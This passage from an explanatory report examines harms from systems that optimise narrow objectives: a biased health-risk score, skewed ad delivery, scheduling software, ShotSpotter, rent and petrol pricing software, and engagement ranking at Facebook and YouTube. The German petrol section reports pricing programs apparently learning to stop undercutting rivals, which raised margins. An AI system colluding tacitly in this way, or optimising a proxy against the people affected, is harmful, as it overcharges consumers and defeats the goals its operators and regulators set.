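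A 2024 federal rule bars discrimination through tools that support decisions about patient care. It requires hospitals and insurers to assess whether such tools use information about race and other protected characteristics, according to Fierce Healthcare. They had until May 2025 to comply, although the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* noted that a reorganisation of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had left its enforcement plans unclear. After a court struck down the protections on gender identity, HHS announced in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing those on race.

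A hospital that checked only whether the 2019 algorithm used race as an input would have missed the problem. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* argues that comparing predicted cost with clinical records for each group before deployment would have exposed it.

*Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) reports that many programmes still rank patients by predicted cost or hospital use. It compared two groups of clinics in Washington State that served 9,266 high-risk patients on Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes. One group kept ranking patients by their risk of needing emergency or hospital care. The other began ranking them by how much the programme was likely to reduce that risk, and its patients had 92.4 fewer such visits per 1,000 member-months. The clinics were not randomly assigned, and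 some of the researchers worked for Waymark, the company that ran the programme.

The same reasoning applies to the 2019 remedy. Illness is a better proxy than cost for how much a patient would benefit from a care coordinator, but it is still imperfect. For example, a comatose patient on a ventilator is extremely ill, but a care coordinator can do little for them.

### An advertisement for science careers

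Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, tested an advertisement for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They ran it on Facebook in 191 countries and asked the platform to show it to both men and women, but over 20 percent more men than women saw it.

Women who saw the advertisement were more likely than men to click on it, so a lack of interest among women does not explain why the delivery system showed it to more men. Lambrecht and Tucker attribute the difference to price. Advertisers compete in auctions for each person's attention, and many, especially retailers, pay extra to reach women. If a thousand views cost $4 for men and $5 for women, and both click equally often, a dollar spent on men buys a quarter more clicks. A system that gets the most clicks from a fixed budget will therefore favour men, even if nobody involved has a view about whether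 men or women should become engineers.

Lambrecht and Tucker found the imbalance in the audience figures that the platform gives its advertisers. They could not inspect the delivery algorithm, so they based their explanation on price data and on ruling out alternatives, such as differences in how often men and women clicked. The harm they documented is unequal access to information, and they did not measure whether any woman missed a job or a course as a result.

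Later audits examined job advertisements. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023) describes the usual method, which is to run advertisements for different professions, let the platform optimise for clicks and compare who sees them. In one such audit, Ali and colleagues (2019) found that Facebook showed advertisements for lumber jobs to an audience that was about 90 percent male, and advertisements for supermarket cashier jobs to one that was 85 percent female. A platform could reply that the audiences differed in their qualifications.

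*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) compared ads for two driving jobs that need similar skills. Domino's delivery drivers were 98 percent male, while more than half of Instacart's were female. Both ads used gender-neutral text and images, but the audience Facebook chose for the Domino's ad had a larger share of men. The audit found no such skew on LinkedIn. The price of advertising to women cannot explain the Facebook result, because it would have affected both ads alike. More likely, Facebook's system used past patterns to predict who would respond.

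Facebook agreed in 2019 to stop American advertisers from selecting audiences for job, housing and credit advertisements by gender. The change did not correct skewed delivery, and it prevented advertisers from paying for a separate campaign to reach more women. Under a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department over housing advertisements, Facebook's parent company, Meta, built a system that compares the people who have seen an advertisement with the people eligible to see it, then adjusts its bids to narrow the gap. Meta later extended the system to job and credit advertisements in the United States.

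In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that Meta's system reduced disparities but raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reaches fewer people overall. The American settlement did not cover other countries, and in February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's delivery of job advertisements there discriminated by sex.

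### Starbucks after 2014

Starbucks promised in 2014 to give more notice of schedules, but complaints continued. In 2015 the Center for Popular Democracy, a group that campaigns for steadier hours, surveyed about 200 baristas. Almost half said they got their schedules a week or less in advance.

New York City passed a law in 2017 that requires fast-food chains to give workers regular schedules, 14 days' notice, and extra pay for late changes. In December 2025 Starbucks agreed to pay about $38.9 million to settle the city's claims that it had broken this law. Most of the money was for more than 15,000 workers, who would typically get $50 for each week they worked between July 2021 and July 2024. City investigators counted more than half a million violations. The case concerned the schedules workers received, so it did not establish how much of the instability came from software and how much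 from managers.

Schneider and Harknett (2019) provide stronger evidence about unstable hours. They surveyed nearly 28,000 hourly workers at large American retail and food companies and found that those with unstable schedules slept worse and reported more distress. People with other problems may end up in the least stable jobs, so the survey cannot prove that schedules caused the difference. The researchers later found that after Seattle passed a scheduling law, workers there improved in sleep and well-being compared with workers in other cities.

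*Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment at the clothing chain Gap that tested whether unstable schedules also hurt the employer. The experiment randomly assigned 19 of 28 stores to adopt steadier schedules, and sales at those stores rose by 7 percent compared with the others. Some of the stores also got extra staff at certain hours, so steadier schedules may not explain the whole increase. Still, the result suggests that a chain that only minimises its wage bill can lose money, like the café with hard trimming. Starbucks may have had a bad proxy as well as a conflict of interest with its baristas.

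### ShotSpotter in Chicago

ShotSpotter uses a network of microphones to pick up gunfire. Software estimates where a sound came from, a reviewer at the company checks the recording, and the police get an alert, usually within a minute. The objective is to detect shootings, including those nobody reports, and get officers to them quickly.

Chicago's police began deploying the system widely in 2016. Over the next six years it led to about 70 dispatches a day, which Hoffmann describes as a twofold increase from before deployment. If each alert occupies two officers for half an hour, 70 alerts take up 70 officer-hours a day. The city did not add officers to match, so people who called 911 about other emergencies had to wait longer.

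Topper and Ferrazares (2024), in *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, measured the delay by comparing police districts that had the system with districts still waiting for it. For the most urgent calls, dispatchers took about a minute (23 percent) longer to send an officer, and officers arrived nearly two minutes later and were 9 percent less likely to make an arrest. The delays were worst when few officers were on duty and when alerts were frequent, as one would expect if alerts were tying up patrol cars needed for calls.

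It is less clear whether the detector itself worked. The company advertised 97 percent accuracy, but that figure relies on police customers to report the detector's mistakes. Chicago's inspector general examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021 and found that police had recorded evidence of a gun crime in 9.1 percent of them. The other alerts may still have been correct, since someone who fires into the air may be gone when the police arrive.

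The dispute affects how to classify the harm. A perfect detector would still have taken officers away from 911 calls, and that part of the delay is integration harm. If many alerts were fireworks or backfiring cars, the time lost on them was caused by the detector's failure, and better software would have reduced it. The response-time study can't separate the two kinds of delay.

Chicago ended the service in September 2024, as Mayor Brandon Johnson had promised in his campaign. Supporters argued that alerts had brought help to gunshot victims when nobody had called. The study of delays did not measure this benefit, so a city cannot decide whether to buy the system from that study alone.

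### Price-setting software

Pricing programs for landlords and petrol stations are designed to raise the user's revenue or profit. A single seller using one may just respond faster to demand, but problems can arise when its competitors use them too.

Suppose two landlords own 100 flats each on opposite sides of a street.

| Rents | Flats the first landlord fills | First landlord's monthly income |
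|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1,500 | 95 | $142,500 |
| Only the first raises to $1,600 | 85 | $136,000 |
| Both charge $1,600 | 92 | $147,200 |
| The first goes back to $1,500 alone | 100 | $150,000 |

The landlords earn more if both charge $1,600, but either could then gain by cutting its rent. That temptation normally keeps rents down. It disappears if the rival's program matches the cut within days, because the first landlord then ends up back at $142,500. Programs that learn this from experience can keep rents high without the landlords ever speaking to each other.

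#### RealPage

RealPage's software recommends rents to landlords across the United States. For years it used private data from competing landlords, such as the rents tenants actually paid. A ProPublica investigation brought the practice to wide attention in October 2022, and the Justice Department and eight states sued the company in August 2024.

*Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2024) compared buildings that used pricing software with buildings that did not, from 2005 to 2019. Buildings that used it raised rents faster in good times and cut them faster in bad times, as they would if the software were simply reading the market well. But rents were also higher where more landlords used the software, even in buildings that did not use it. Calder-Wang and Kim estimated that coordination added about $25 a month to the rent of each flat. Building on this research,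 the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated in 2024 that it added $70 a month for flats priced by the software.

In November 2025 the Justice Department proposed a settlement under which RealPage would stop using competitors' private data to set current rents and would train its models on private data only if it was at least 12 months old. The company admitted no wrongdoing and paid no fine. By then more than two dozen landlords had agreed to pay tenants over $141 million in a separate class action. Because of these agreements, the courts did not have to decide whether the software had broken the law.

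In August 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit by Las Vegas hotel guests, ruling that competing hotels do not restrain trade merely because each licenses the same pricing software. The case did not involve the pooling of confidential data that was central to the RealPage suits. In October 2025 New York banned software that coordinates rents among landlords, and California restricted shared pricing algorithms more generally.

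#### Petrol stations

The Kalibrate case, Incident 1559 in the AI Incident Database, involves a similar accusation about petrol in California. Atherton dates the incident to 22 June 2022, but the database added it between May and July 2026. The allegation alone does not establish how much more drivers paid.

The best measurements of such an effect come from Germany, where the law has required petrol stations to report their price changes to a federal office since 2013. Assad, Clark and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), used these records to study what happened when pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Because they had no list of the stations that bought it, they looked for stations that suddenly began to change prices more often and in smaller steps, and to respond faster to rivals.

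When two stations that were each other's only local competitor both adopted the software, their margins rose by 28 percent, according to the first version of the study in 2020. Margins did not rise if only one of the two adopted it, or at stations with no local competitor. This suggests the software did more than help stations judge demand, because better demand estimates should also have raised margins at stations with no rival. The increase took about a year to appear, which fits the idea that the programs gradually learned not to undercut each other.

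The study may have counted some stations as adopters when they had changed their pricing at the same moment for other reasons. The researchers tried to limit the bias from stations' own choices by using adoption decisions across each brand. They found no evidence that the owners had agreed on anything.

### What the objectives left out

The five systems left out different things, and the omissions call for different remedies.

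| Case | What the system pursued | What it left out | A change aimed at the omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-risk score | Accurate forecasts of cost | Medical need, the real goal behind the proxy | Predict illness or benefit |
| Science-careers advertisement | Clicks for the money | Women's chance to see it | Require a balanced audience |
| Starbucks schedules | Staffing matched to trade | Baristas, who had no place in the objective | Give workers notice and pay for changes |
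| ShotSpotter | Fast response to gunfire | Delays elsewhere in the same police force | Count officers' time as a cost |
| Pricing software | Each seller's revenue or profit | The joint effect of many sellers' programs | Limit shared data and shared software |

The hospital had the best reason to correct its own omission, because a programme for the sickest patients fails at its purpose if it misses them. The manufacturer could also fix the problem easily by changing the target and keeping the same data and method. Chicago's police had a reason to care about slower responses too, but they would have had to look at 911 records as well as the detector's results. A landlord has no such incentive, because landlords gain from the higher rents that tenants pay. A more complete account of the landlord's interests would therefore not help the tenants.

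Some cases belong in more than one row. Thousands of other advertisers' bids set the price of showing the science advertisement to women, so the imbalance in who saw it was also a joint effect. Starbucks may have moved a cost within its own business if baristas quit and managers had to train replacements. In both cases, an audit of the program alone would have missed the effect.

### Whether the harm was unintended

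The harm from the health-risk score fits the description "unintended" well, since the manufacturer confirmed the bias on its own data and worked with the researchers to reduce it. But the harm was foreseeable, because Obermeyer and colleagues note that researchers had known for at least two decades that less is spent on Black patients for the same level of need. Reducing costs was also one aim of the programme, so the choice of target was not just a clumsy attempt to measure health.

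Nobody who bought the science-careers advertisement wanted fewer women to see it. Once the audits appeared, however, the platform was running a system that it knew could skew delivery. Starbucks was in the same position after the 2014 story. In Chicago, the delay was a side effect that no one had a motive to cause, but a dispatcher could have predicted that more calls for the same number of officers would mean longer waits.

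Whether the harm was unintended is disputed in the pricing cases. The Justice Department's complaint quoted RealPage's own descriptions of its products, including "a rising tide raises all ships", as evidence that the company wanted landlords to gain together. RealPage responded that its software helps landlords respond to supply and demand, and that they are free to reject its recommendations. If the government was right, the harm resembles that in the Naver and Coupang cases, which Hoffmann classifies as harm by design. In the German case, each station owner presumably wanted higher margins, but the study gives no reason to think that any of them planned for competition to weaken.

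### How common such harms are

The five cases show how working systems can cause serious harm, but not how often they do. People studied these systems because they suspected a problem or had unusually good data, and a scheduling program that causes no complaints is unlikely to be studied. The audit that found no skew on LinkedIn is a useful exception, but researchers would need many more such results to estimate a rate.

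The health-risk study covered one algorithm at one hospital, with a check on the manufacturer's national data, but by industry estimates, tools of this kind assess about 200 million Americans a year. The Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, all by how well they predicted cost. Similar bias is therefore likely in the others, but its size would depend on each product's data and on how each hospital uses the score.

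Of the five, the German study comes closest to measuring how widespread a harm is, since it used prices from stations across the country. It still had to infer which stations used the software, because the law required them to report their prices but not how they set them.

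## Engagement ranking in company documents and court records

Outsiders know more about how social media companies rank posts than about how petrol stations set prices, because leaks and lawsuits have released thousands of internal documents. Some give the exact numbers a company put into its ranking software, and others contain warnings employees wrote years before the public heard of any harm.

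### How an engagement ranker works

When someone opens a feed, the ranking software looks at each post it could show and estimates, from that person's past behaviour, how likely they are to like it, comment on it, share it and so on. It multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and shows the posts with the highest totals first:

score = (w₁ × p₁) + (w₂ × p₂) + … + (wₙ × pₙ)

Here p₁ is the predicted probability of one action, such as a like, and w₁ is the weight on that action. The software estimates the probabilities from data, but the company's staff choose the weights.

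Suppose Maria's feed has room for one of two posts, and a like has a weight of 1.

| Post | Chance Maria likes it | Chance she comments | Score if a comment has weight 2 | Score if a comment has weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's graduation photo | 20% | 2% | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| A row about closing a local school | 8% | 6% | 0.20 | 0.68 |

The photo ranks higher at the lower weight and the argument ranks higher at the higher one, with the order changing once a comment is worth more than three likes. Maria's tastes are the same in both cases, and the predictions may be perfectly accurate. The formula also counts an insult the same as a congratulation, because both are comments.

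In 2023, Twitter published part of its ranking code, which gave a like a weight of 0.5, a reply 13.5 and a report of abuse minus 369. A reply therefore counted as much as 27 likes, and a 1 percent chance that the user would report a post outweighed seven certain likes. Staff can use negative weights to include harms in the ranking objective, but only those that users signal with a click.

### YouTube and watch time

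YouTube's early recommendations favoured videos that people were likely to click on. This rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, since a viewer who left after five seconds counted as much as one who stayed to the end. In 2012 YouTube began to favour videos that people spent more time watching, first in its suggestions and then in its search results. Cristos Goodrow, an engineering executive there, wrote in a 2021 company post that views immediately fell by 20 percent. YouTube kept the change because it believed viewers were better served.

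The move replaced a bad proxy with a better one, but it also suited the company, which can show more advertisements to people who watch longer. In John Doerr's business book *Measure What Matters* (2018), Goodrow describes the goal YouTube set in late 2012 of reaching a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, about ten times the level at the time. The goal counted all hours equally, including those that viewers later regretted, and YouTube reached it in October 2016.

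Bloomberg reported in 2019, after interviewing more than 20 current and former employees, that YouTube managers had put off staff proposals to curb recommendations of extreme and conspiratorial videos because the managers were preoccupied with engagement. YouTube answered that its main focus for the past two years had been its hardest content problems. It had also begun that year to recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. Goodrow's post adds that YouTube asks viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counts time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime".

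Bloomberg's account comes mostly from the memories of people who had argued for the rejected proposals. It is good evidence that staff raised the problem, but much weaker evidence of how many viewers the recommendations harmed.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family over articles and videos that people consume passively. He cited research that connecting with people is good for well-being, and he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

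The details became public in 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave thousands of pages of internal documents to the US authorities and the press. According to the Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (2021), a like earned one point in the new system, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a substantial comment, message or reshare earned 30. Facebook then adjusted the points depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

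The documents also revealed a second motive. Comments, likes and original posts had declined during 2017, and staff worried that people might eventually stop using the site. The memos about this decline do not prove that the public explanation was false, because a change that made people talk to their friends would have served both users and the company.

Facebook's data scientists soon found that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts towards outrage because it now reached more people. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had taken its posts from half negative to 80 percent negative. Company researchers wrote that the approach had "unhealthy side effects" on political and news content, and others found that misinformation and violent material were unusually common among reshared posts.

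Staff proposed several remedies, including no longer giving extra credit to posts that the software expected to set off long chains of reshares. Facebook made this change for civic and health content in 2020. An internal memo from that April recorded Zuckerberg's reluctance to extend it if it meant "a material tradeoff" with the interaction measure. By then the company knew the measure had produced a side effect, and it was weighing the remedy against that same measure.

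Facebook replied that the purpose of the change was in its name, and that research supported favouring conversations between friends and family. A spokesperson said a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, because partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, an engineering vice president, told the Journal that people will exploit any optimisation in some way, and that the company had a team to deal with this. These replies address the claim that Facebook created polarisation, but its researchers had written, more narrowly, that a particular set of weights rewarded divisive posts. Facebook did not dispute that they had found this.

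### The weight on anger

The angry-face emoji is the clearest case in the documents because staff changed its weight in the ranking several times and recorded the results. In 2017, Facebook began counting each emoji reaction as five likes. An employee warned that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replied, "It's possible." The Washington Post reported the exchange in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (2021).

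| When | Weight of an angry reaction, in likes |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 |
| Early 2020 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 |

In 2019, Facebook data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. When the company cut the weight of angry reactions in its ranking to zero, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook did not fall.

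The last result weakens the idea that Facebook kept the weight because anger was profitable, since removing it caused the company no measurable loss, at least in the short run. The delay may have come from inertia, disagreement among teams, or fear of a loss that did not occur. Facebook said it keeps working to understand which content creates negative experiences, including posts with a disproportionate share of angry reactions, so that it can show that content to fewer people.

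### Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. Hatred of the Rohingya had circulated on Facebook for years. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that Facebook had been a useful instrument for people spreading hate in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet.

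Much of this was misuse. The New York Times reported in 2018 that as many as 700 military personnel had worked on a covert operation that used pages about pop stars and other entertainment to spread propaganda. Moderation also failed badly. In early 2015 Facebook had only two people who could review posts in Burmese, according to a Reuters investigation. In August 2018 Reuters found that more than 1,000 posts, comments and images attacking the Rohingya or other Muslims were still on the site.

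In November 2018, Facebook published an assessment of its effect on human rights in Myanmar, which it had commissioned from BSR, a consultancy on responsible business. BSR interviewed about 60 people and recommended that Facebook enforce its rules more strictly, add staff with local knowledge and prepare for the 2020 election. When it released the report, Facebook admitted that it had not done enough to prevent people from using its platform "to foment division and incite offline violence". Both the report and the company's response concentrated on what users posted and how quickly Facebook removed it, and barely addressed whether the ranking software had spread the posts.

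Amnesty International argues in *The Social Atrocity* (2022) that Facebook's algorithms actively amplified hatred of the Rohingya. Its evidence includes an internal Facebook document from 2019, in which staff wrote that features such as recommendations and optimising for engagement were a significant part of why hateful speech flourished on the platform. According to another document, about 70 percent of the views of a video of Ashin Wirathu, a monk notorious for anti-Muslim preaching, came from people to whom Facebook had suggested it after they played something else.

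Facebook staff examined the Wirathu video in 2020, three years after the worst violence, and the 2019 document was not specifically about Myanmar. The 2018 change to the News Feed came too late to contribute to the attacks of August 2017, although Facebook ranked posts by predicted engagement long before then. It is also hard to separate the effect of the recommendation software from that of poor moderation. Facebook had banned Wirathu in 2018, so better moderation would have removed the video before the software could suggest it to anyone.

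Measuring what ranking added would require comparing the feeds that people in Myanmar saw in 2017 with the feeds they would have seen under another rule, such as newest first, and only Facebook had the data. The evidence that moderation failed is therefore much stronger than the evidence about ranking, and blaming the algorithm alone understates the military's responsibility. Meta, as the company is now called, replied to Amnesty that it supports efforts to hold the military accountable for its crimes, and that local civil society groups and international institutions guide its safety work in Myanmar.

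### The American trials

American law generally shields platforms from liability for what users post. KQED reported that plaintiffs avoided this protection by arguing that companies knowingly designed their products in ways that could harm children.

One of these cases went to trial in Los Angeles. KGM, a 20-year-old woman who sued under her initials, testified that she started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, and that her addiction to social media had worsened her mental health. On 25 March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. It awarded $3 million in compensation and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*). The jury assigned 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 percent to YouTube. Ten of the 12 jurors agreed, one more than the law required.

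KGM's lawyers only had to persuade the jury that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her problems, not that social media was the main cause. The judge also told jurors to disregard the content of the posts and videos KGM saw. Her lawyers instead emphasised autoplay, notifications and infinite scroll, which keeps loading posts without end. The verdict therefore concerns all the features that hold a user's attention, taken together, and does not show how much harm came from the order of the posts.

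Meta argued that KGM's difficulties came from a turbulent home life and that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. After the verdict, it called teen mental health "profoundly complex" and said it could not be linked to a single app. YouTube argued that it is a video service like television, not a social network, and that KGM's use had fallen as she got older. According to its data, she watched YouTube Shorts, its endless feed of short videos, for about one minute a day on average. Both companies pointed to the safety tools they offer. The trial judge refused in June to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported Meta's appeal in July, and YouTube appealed a few days later.

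A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had wilfully broken the state's consumer protection laws and hidden the extent of the harm to children's mental health. The jury set the penalty at $375 million. Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids* reported that a judge later added $567 million and ordered measures to protect young users. Meta told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it would appeal. It said it works hard to keep people safe, is open about the difficulty of finding and removing "bad actors or harmful content", and remains confident in its record of protecting teenagers.

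The largest case ended without a verdict. Four states began a trial against Meta in a federal court in Oakland, California, on 18 August, on behalf of a larger group. Eight days later the company settled for up to $17 billion over ten years. The terms in the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) include these defaults and options for users under 18:

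- a limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift;
- no notifications at night or during the school day;
- no display of the number of likes;
- the choice of a feed that is not personalised.

Only the last of these directly affects ranking, and a teenager has to choose it. The others limit how long the software can influence someone but do not change its objective.

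Meta admitted no wrongdoing. It said that a safe experience for teenagers was "an absolute imperative" and that it had worked with the states to set a new standard for the industry, which it urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt. About 30 percent of the money depends on those two rivals accepting similar limits and paying a matching sum, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026). The Daily Journal reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers doubted this would happen and worried about teenagers whose parents cannot or will not supervise their accounts. She approved the settlement the same day. If Meta pays the full $17 billion, its average annual payment will be less than 1 percent of its 2025 revenue.

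Individuals and school districts can still sue. In July the four main platforms faced more than 3,000 individual complaints, according to Claims Journal's *Snap Nears Settlement of Addiction Case Ahead of Jury Trial* (2026). The next case set for trial in Los Angeles ended that month when the plaintiff, a Florida teenager, dropped his claim against Meta after settling with YouTube, TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat. On 2 November Snap settled with two other teenagers mid-trial, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026). Settlements and dropped claims are both poor evidence of whether the allegations were true. Companies settle for many reasons, including the cost of a trial and the risk of a bad precedent.

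### What the sums measure

The size of an award is also a poor guide to the size of the harm. In a second New Mexico case against Meta, about privacy and the moderation of misinformation and hate speech on Facebook, jurors counted 43,899,720 violations, according to *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026). At the legal maximum of $5,000 each, that comes to about $219 billion. In October a judge reduced it to $25 billion. Neither figure is an estimate of what users lost. KGM's $3 million was compensation for an injury, but it was a jury's valuation of the harm to one person.

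Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that experts reject the science behind the verdicts. It also accuses plaintiffs' lawyers of relabelling editorial decisions about other people's posts as product defects. The legal objection is for the appeal courts to decide. The scientific objection has some force, because a jury that hears one woman's history cannot see how she would have fared without Instagram. Experiments on many users are better suited to that question. But the jury also decided what Meta and YouTube knew, and a dispute over average effects does not change the evidence on that point.

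### Internal research on teenagers

The lawsuits grew out of an earlier leak. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal published slides from Haugen's documents, including one with the line "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had body image problems, and that some of the research involved as few as 40 teenagers. One survey covered 12 issues, including loneliness and anxiety. On every issue except body image, girls who struggled with it more often said that Instagram helped than that it hurt. Readers who saw only the slide got a worse picture than the full survey supports. But the survey relied on the girls' own judgments, and people are often wrong about what makes them feel better or worse.

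Documents from the federal litigation describe a 2020 Meta study, code-named Project Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Court filings unsealed in November 2025 allege that Meta then ended the research and privately blamed the result on negative media coverage. One employee objected that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another compared keeping quiet about the findings to what tobacco companies had done.

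Meta said it stopped the study because the method was flawed, and that people who expected to feel better without Facebook did so. This criticism is reasonable, since participants know they have left Facebook, but it is also a reason to design a better study. Meta added that the full record would show it had spent a decade listening to parents and making changes to protect teenagers.

Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified in Oakland that internal studies found much higher rates of harmful experiences than the company acknowledged publicly (Ruwitch, 2026, *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement*). In an example from the states' complaint, Meta reported in 2021 that less than 0.05 percent of views on Instagram were of content that broke its rules on suicide and self-injury. In an internal survey that year, 8.4 percent of users aged 13 to 15 said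 that in the past week they had seen someone on Instagram harm themselves or threaten to.

Both numbers could be correct, because prohibited posts can make up a tiny share of views and still reach a large share of users. A teenager who looks at 200 posts a day sees 1,400 a week, and at a rate of 0.05 percent would see a prohibited post about twice every three weeks. Meta had both numbers when it chose which one to publish. Whether the public figure was misleading depends on what parents took it to mean.

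### The European Commission's proceedings

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The European Commission can enforce it without proving that a platform injured anyone. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design breaks this law. Infinite scroll "rewards" users with new content and can push them into "autopilot mode", according to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). TikTok called the findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform" and promised to challenge them by every available means.

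In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Instagram and Facebook. It wants Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll, as Stanciuc (2026) reported for The Next Web. The maximum fine is 6 percent of worldwide turnover, or about $12 billion for Meta.

In November the Commission told TikTok to change its main feed because of a "rabbit hole effect", and warned that the recommendation algorithm risks exposing children and vulnerable users to harmful content, according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate". All three sets of findings are preliminary, and the companies can contest them before any decision. In the OECD's terms, they describe a hazard more than an incident, because they concern harm the designs could do to users.

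### How much the companies foresaw

The records are most useful for judging intent. For the health-risk score, researchers could only argue that the manufacturer should have known. At Facebook, an employee warned in writing about the danger of the reaction weights, data scientists later confirmed it, and the weight on anger stayed above zero until September 2020. Under Hoffmann's approach, the harm might begin as an unintentional side effect and move towards "reckless disregard" as the evidence accumulated. The warnings about Myanmar came from outside the company. Reuters reported that a researcher met a Facebook executive in 2013 about hate speech there, and that a technology entrepreneur warned staff at headquarters in 2015 that Facebook could play the role radio had played in the Rwandan genocide.

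Hindsight makes warnings like these look clearer than they were. In a company with tens of thousands of employees, someone warns about almost everything, and journalists and lawyers quote the warnings that came true. "It's possible" is also much weaker than a forecast. To judge how foreseeable a harm was, an investigator would need to know how many similar warnings did not come true, and neither whistleblowers nor plaintiffs have much reason to collect those. This objection is weaker once a company has its own measurements, as Facebook did by 2019.

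Leaks and lawsuits also expose companies unequally. Meta appears often in this record partly because it employed many social scientists, who wrote down what they found, and because Haugen worked there. A company that never studied its effects on teenagers would have fewer damaging memos for a court to unseal, even if its product did more harm. If courts treat internal research mainly as proof of guilt, executives have a reason to commission less of it.

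## Engagement ranking in experiments and audits

Researchers outside the platforms can measure some effects of engagement ranking without relying on documents from leaks or lawsuits. In an audit, they compare the posts a ranker selects with another selection, usually the newest posts from the accounts a person follows. In an experiment, they randomly assign people to different feeds and compare what they then do, feel or believe. Many of these studies use a browser extension, a small program that participants install on their computers and that can record or rearrange a feed without the platform's cooperation.

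There is strong evidence that engagement ranking changes what users see. The evidence that it conflicts with what they say they want is reasonably good, but comes almost entirely from X (formerly Twitter). The evidence that it does them lasting harm is weak, especially for teenagers, the group at the centre of the American lawsuits.

### What users see

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of the Twitter feeds of 806 American adults in February 2023. The researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranker had chosen for each person, and they also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in shuffled order.

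| Measure | Ranked tweets compared with newest tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Partisanship, political tweets | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility to the author's political opponents | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 SD |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

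SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely a quantity varies. If scores follow a bell curve, a rise of 0.47 SD moves an average tweet to about the 68th percentile, while a rise of 0.06 SD moves it only to the 52nd. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, but the researchers got a similar pattern when they used a language model to rate the tweets' anger, partisanship and hostility.

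In the summer of 2023, after Twitter had changed owners and been renamed X, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026) collected the first 100 posts from both the ranked and the chronological feeds of several hundred American users. Posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Posts from news organisations were 58 percent less common in the ranked feed, and posts from political activists were 27 percent more common. Conservative posts were 20 percent more common in the ranked feed, while liberal posts were only 3 percent more common.

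Ranking can reduce some kinds of harmful content in a feed while increasing others. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment from late 2020 that moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a newest-first feed. On both platforms, these users saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources than users who kept the ranked feed. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more posts from moderate friends.

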